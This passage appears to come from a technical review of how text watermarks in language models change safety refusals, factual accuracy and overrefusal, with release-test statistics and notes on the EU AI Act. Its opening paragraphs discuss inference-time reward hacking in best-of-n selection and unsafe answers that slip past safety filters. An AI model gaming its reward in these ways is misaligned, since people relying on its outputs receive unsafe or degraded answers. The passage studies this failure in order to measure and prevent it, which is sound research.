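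Huang, Block and colleagues also warn, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, that increasing n can lower performance in this way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the decline is inevitable and proposes HedgeTune, a method for choosing settings such as n to stop before the decline begins. These warnings apply much more to dozens of candidates than to the two to four that Verma and colleagues recommend, but they are a reason to doubt that raising n is a simple way to offset a stronger watermark.

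A developer can also select less aggressively. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a rule that picks among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). A small λ nearly always picks the highest score, and a large one makes the choice almost random. As n grows, the result approaches

P*(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

which has the same form as the ideal result of alignment training, with λ in place of the penalty weight β. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 1 and four candidates, the paper's bound puts the remaining divergence at no more than about 0.07. With a watermark, though, P is the watermarked model's distribution, so the formula carries over whatever distortion the watermark has introduced. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that eliminates reward hacking in theory,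 but acknowledges that it may be too conservative in practice.

For harmful requests, safety depends heavily on whether the reward model scores a refusal higher than a helpful answer. If it always does, four unwatermarked tries at a 10% rate of compliance almost never produce an unsafe result. If it instead scores the helpful answer higher for a particular kind of request, the same four tries raise compliance from 10% to 34%, because it will select an unsafe answer whenever at least one of the four is unsafe. The fall in unsafe answers that Verma and colleagues measured shows that their reward models usually scored safe answers higher on those prompts. This result is weaker evidence about new attacks, which a reward model may misscore more often.

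Adding a safety filter before the selection doesn't fully solve this. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers the case where both the filter and the reward model make mistakes. Some unsafe answers pass the filter, and choosing the answer with the highest reward can then favour them. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one unsafe answer passes.

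Factual errors are a different problem, because a reward model may not detect that "May 12" has become "May 21". If a watermarked model gets a fact wrong 15% of the time and its errors are independent, two answers will both be wrong only about 2% of the time. A reward model that always picked a correct answer when there was one would therefore cut the error rate to about 2%, while one that didn't detect such errors would leave it at 15%. The TruthfulQA results don't show where real reward models fall between these extremes, but testing Alignment Resampling on the passage-based questions of Ye and colleagues would show this directly.

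## Combining watermarks with safety training and release tests

Alignment Resampling corrects a watermarked model's answers one at a time, after release. To find the damage before release, a developer has to run the safety tests with the watermark on. Suppose a company will release a model only if it complies with at most 12% of a set of harmful prompts. In the nine-to-one example, the unwatermarked model complies with 10% and passes. But the public uses the watermarked version, which with KGW at δ = 2 complies with 15% on average, above the company's limit.

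It is unclear how often this happens. The live test on Gemini compared users' ratings with the watermark on and off, but ratings are a poor measure of refusals. The studies discussed so far don't establish whether Google or Anthropic also measures refusals with the watermark on. Dang and colleagues say the field has no standard metrics for a watermark's effect on a model's usefulness, so two developers running such tests might not get comparable results.

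### Who marks text, and what the law asks for

Google watermarks Gemini's answers, and Anthropic has announced a scheme for Claude. OpenAI built a text watermark for ChatGPT but had not deployed it when Dang and colleagues wrote in 2025. They cite feedback suggesting that people might use the service less, and worries about penalties for users.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text. Article 50(2) and Recital 133, which explains the law's purpose, call for marking that is "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust" as far as technology allows. These criteria describe the mark and don't cover whether the marked model still refuses harmful requests or gets its facts right. In *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, Souverain (2025) proposes tests for the criteria, including tests of the model's output quality, but this is one researcher's interpretation.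 According to Souverain, neither the Act nor its code of practice explains how the criteria apply to particular watermarks, and no existing method satisfies all four.

Under these criteria, a provider could therefore raise δ until its watermark was easy to detect, without having to check the effect on refusals. Other safety duties in the Act might still cover the model.

### Adding the watermark last

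The simplest approach is to finish safety training, switch the watermark on and repeat the safety tests. The developer should run these tests on the production software, with the real key, strength, hash length, temperature and chat template, because any of these can change behaviour. Testing this way would also expose software faults, such as a watermarking program that ignores the top-p setting.

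A new key requires no training, but it needs its own test because one key may shift refusals more than another. For KGW and the standard Gumbel watermark, the developer can do part of this test without generating any answers, because a key's effect on the first token follows from the model's original probabilities. The developer can run each prompt once, store those probabilities and calculate how 1,000 different keys would change the first token. Only keys that leave the balance between refusing and complying roughly unchanged would go on to the full test, which is still necessary because a watermark can also change later parts of the answer.

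If the model fails a release test, the developer can lower the watermark's strength or leave the first several tokens unmarked, then test again. Neither change alters the model's parameters, so both are much easier to reverse than the alternatives.

### Training with the watermark active

Verma and colleagues suggest that future work build their resampling into preference training. They don't set out a procedure, but one version would have the watermarked model write several answers to each training prompt, use a reward model to pick the best, and adjust the watermarked model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. After release, the model would need to write only one answer per request. A simpler version would skip the selection and run ordinary reinforcement learning with the watermark on. It is not yet known how well either version would protect refusals.

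With KGW, training could compensate for the average drop in refusals. In the nine-to-one example, the model's refusal rate without the watermark would have to rise from 90% to about 94% to bring the watermarked average back to 90%. The model would still be inconsistent, refusing only 68% of the time when the refusal token was red and the compliance token green, but 99% of the time with the colours reversed.

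Training with a single key could compensate more exactly, because the first token of every answer has the same green list if the hash is short. But the model would then depend on that key. Suppose the refusal token is red, "Sure" is green, and the trained model refuses 10% of a group of harmless requests with the watermark on. It would refuse 45% of them if the developer switched the watermark off, and 86% if a new key reversed the colours. Changing the key could therefore mean retraining the model. Training with many keys would avoid this dependence, but it would correct only the average effect across keys.

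Training could also weaken the watermark. When the green bonus leads to a lower reward, the updates will tend to lower the logits of the green tokens responsible, which cancels part of the watermark signal. If the watermark uses one key and a short hash, the model might learn enough of the green lists to do this throughout an answer. The training objective would therefore need to include detection as well as reward.

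This kind of training offers little benefit for the standard Gumbel watermark. If every training answer uses a fresh key, the answers have the same distribution as ordinary samples, so the training is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. If every answer uses the same key, each prompt produces only one answer, so the reward model has no alternatives to compare.

### Putting the signal in the weights

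A developer can also change the model's weights, the parameters that determine its logits, so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text. This method is mainly meant for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out a separate watermarking step. It also ensures that anyone who tests the released model is testing the watermarked one.

#### Reinforcement learning with a detector

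*Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that can combine watermarking with safety training:

1. Train a detector, itself a language model, to give higher scores to the model's answers than to human-written ones.
2. Hold the detector fixed and train the language model to produce answers with a high combined reward.
3. Hold the language model fixed and train the detector on its latest answers.
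4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The combined reward for answer y to prompt x is

α · r(x, y) + (1 − α) · D(x, y)

where r is the usual alignment reward, D is the detector's score and α sets the balance between them. The experiments used α = 0.5. At that setting, an answer that loses one point of alignment reward still counts as an improvement if it gains more than one point from the detector. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits such trades but doesn't rule them out.

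The paper tested the method on questions from a safety dataset and used a separate model to score the answers, with higher scores for safer answers.

| Model | Version | Safety score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Aligned, no watermark training | 10.46 | 0.990 |
| OPT-1.3B | Watermark in the weights | 10.73 | 1.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | KGW | 10.38 | 0.793 |
| Llama2-7B | Aligned, no watermark training | 2.95 | 0.986 |
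| Llama2-7B | Watermark in the weights | 2.70 | 0.995 |
| Llama2-7B | KGW | 2.01 | 0.861 |

Watermark training raised the safety score slightly for one model and lowered it slightly for the other. KGW lowered it for both models, although its signal was much harder to detect. These results are encouraging for watermark training, but the scores are reported without margins of error and don't show whether overrefusals changed.

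The detection results also need careful reading, because the detector reached an AUROC of 0.986 on Llama2-7B before any watermark training, just by learning to distinguish the model's writing from human writing. In later work, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026, *OpenStamp*) found that with this method the model either repeated itself or produced text with an unacceptably low detection rate. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025, *MarkTune*) could not get useful detection on their datasets.

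#### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" that has an ordinary watermark. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, write one version of the training loss as

loss = Σ_t KL(teacher's watermarked probabilities at step t ‖ student's probabilities at step t)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is zero only when the student matches the watermarked teacher at every step. A perfect student would therefore also copy the behaviour that the watermark had changed. If KGW had lowered the teacher's refusal rate from 90% to 85%, the student would refuse 85% of the time too.

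In practice, student models learn some watermarks much better than others. In Xue and colleagues' tests, raising KGW's δ from 1 to 2 increased the student's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.99, but also raised the student's perplexity from 4.1 to 5.0. When the green list depended on a longer context of two tokens, the AUROC was only 0.54 even at δ = 2, close to chance. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also reports that watermarks with less distortion are harder to learn. Distillation therefore works best with watermarks most likely to change the model's behaviour.

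#### Small changes to the weights

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, skip the training and add a small amount of random noise to one layer of the model. The noise ξ, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, is the key. To check a text, the detector calculates the gradient g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely, and compares it with the noise:

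score = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ · ‖g‖)

The numerator is large when the two point in similar directions. For text written independently of the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues' MarkTune starts from this noise, then trains the model using the detection score as a reward and a penalty to keep its text close to human writing or a stronger model's output. When Qwen3-4B-Base continued news articles, this training raised detection from 78.8% to 96.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. Perplexity was 5.04, compared with 5.16 for GaussMark and 4.92 without a watermark.

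Bakshi and colleagues' OpenStamp changes the layer that turns the model's internal state into logits. It groups contexts by meaning and gives each group its own green list. This helps the watermark survive paraphrasing, but it could also shift refusal rates for whole topics. KGW's lists change with the exact wording, so after the first few tokens their effects on similar answers partly cancel out. Under OpenStamp, many requests about malware might share a list that makes compliance more likely, while requests about fraud share one that makes refusal more likely. OpenStamp blends several lists at each step, which should weaken this effect, but developers would still be wise to test refusals separately for each type of harm.

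Neither set of published capability tests would reveal such a shift, because a model can keep the abilities they measure and still become more willing to explain how to write malware. Zhao and colleagues found that MarkTune preserved most of the model's accuracy in general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on three benchmarks of reasoning and reading comprehension and found its results statistically indistinguishable from the unwatermarked model's.

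#### Later training and new keys

Instruction training can erase much of the watermark signal from the answers where it matters most. Bakshi and colleagues watermarked Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on the Alpaca instruction dataset. The table shows how much of the fine-tuned model's text their detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | News articles | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
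| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Distilled KGW | 95% | 9% |

A developer who watermarks a model before aligning it may therefore lose the watermark in chat answers, but adding it afterwards changes a model that is already aligned. Training for both goals together avoids this choice in principle, though later researchers struggled to use the method that does this.

Updating a model can also weaken its watermark. Xue and colleagues designed OpenMark to resist fine-tuning, but after 1,500 steps of it, the detector caught only 37% of the model's texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. A developer who fine-tunes a watermarked model to fix a safety problem should therefore retest both the watermark and the refusals.

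Changing the watermark key requires changing the model's weights. GaussMark needs only a new draw of noise for this, while MarkTune needs another training run. Either way, the new model needs its own safety tests, and copies people have already downloaded keep the old key. OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original final layer secret, so it can't protect a model whose unwatermarked weights are already public.

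### Designing a release test

For a fixed key, an easily detectable watermark can't keep a model close enough to the original to guarantee that refusals barely change. If a detector flags 90% of the watermarked model's answers and 1% of the original's, the two models differ by 89 percentage points in how often they produce flagged text. A bound that covers every kind of difference between them must therefore be at least 89 points, which would allow refusals to change by that much too. Block and colleagues argue that this kind of distance is too strict a measure of quality, since many differences don't matter to readers. That seems right, but it also means that refusals have to be measured directly.

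A sound test would give the model the same prompts with and without the watermark, keeping the temperature and other sampling settings the same. When comparing several watermarks, researchers should first tune them to the same detection rate, such as 90% at a 1% false-positive rate, on answers of the product's usual length. The prompts should include harmful and harmless requests, and researchers should report unsafe answers and overrefusals together. A second unwatermarked run would show how much the model's answers vary between runs.

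#### How many prompts

Let b be the share of prompts that the model refuses only without the watermark, and c the share that it refuses only with it. The refusal rate falls by d = b − c. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

n ≈ 7.85 · (b + c − d²) / d²

prompts, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Prompts with the same outcome in both versions add nothing to the uncertainty, so the answer depends heavily on how often the outcomes differ.

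| Prompts with different outcomes (b + c) | Prompts needed to detect a 2-point change |
|---|---|
| 5% | 970 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 17.5% | 3,430 |
| 25% | 4,900 |

*The Instability of Safety* found 90.3% agreement for single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, which implies that two independent runs should disagree on at most about 17.5% of prompts. A reasonable plan would therefore use 2,000 to 3,500 harmful prompts, and as many harmless ones if a two-point rise in overrefusal matters equally. Verma and colleagues' 3,819 harmful prompts are enough for one key. Their 680 harmless prompts are only enough to reliably detect changes of at least 3.5 to 4.5 points or so, but the shifts they reported for Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B were larger than that.

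Detecting a two-point change is also a coarse target for a model that rarely fails. In the earlier example, KGW would double compliance with harmful requests from 0.1% to 0.2%, and detecting that change would take about 23,500 prompts.

A watermark may be harmful even if a test finds no statistically significant change. Suppose the outcomes with and without the watermark differ on 10% of 2,000 prompts, and the refusal rate falls by 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a 2.4-point fall to a 0.4-point rise, so the developer can't rule out a two-point fall. The developer should decide before the test how large a change it will accept, and release the model only if the whole interval stays within that limit.

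#### How many keys

A company that will use one key needs to test that key on the full number of prompts, and results from other keys can't replace those tests. If it tries 20 keys and keeps the one with the best results, some of that key's advantage will be luck, so it should test that key again on new prompts.

Researchers who want to know what a watermark does in general need to test many keys. Suppose its effect on refusals varies between keys with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and 15% of prompts have different outcomes with and without the watermark. With 3,000 prompts per key, detecting an average change of 2 points would take about 19 keys and 57,000 watermarked answers. With 300 different prompts for each key, it would take about 28 keys but only 8,400 answers. Extra keys take almost no extra work for watermarks applied during sampling, but each would require another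 training run for MarkTune.
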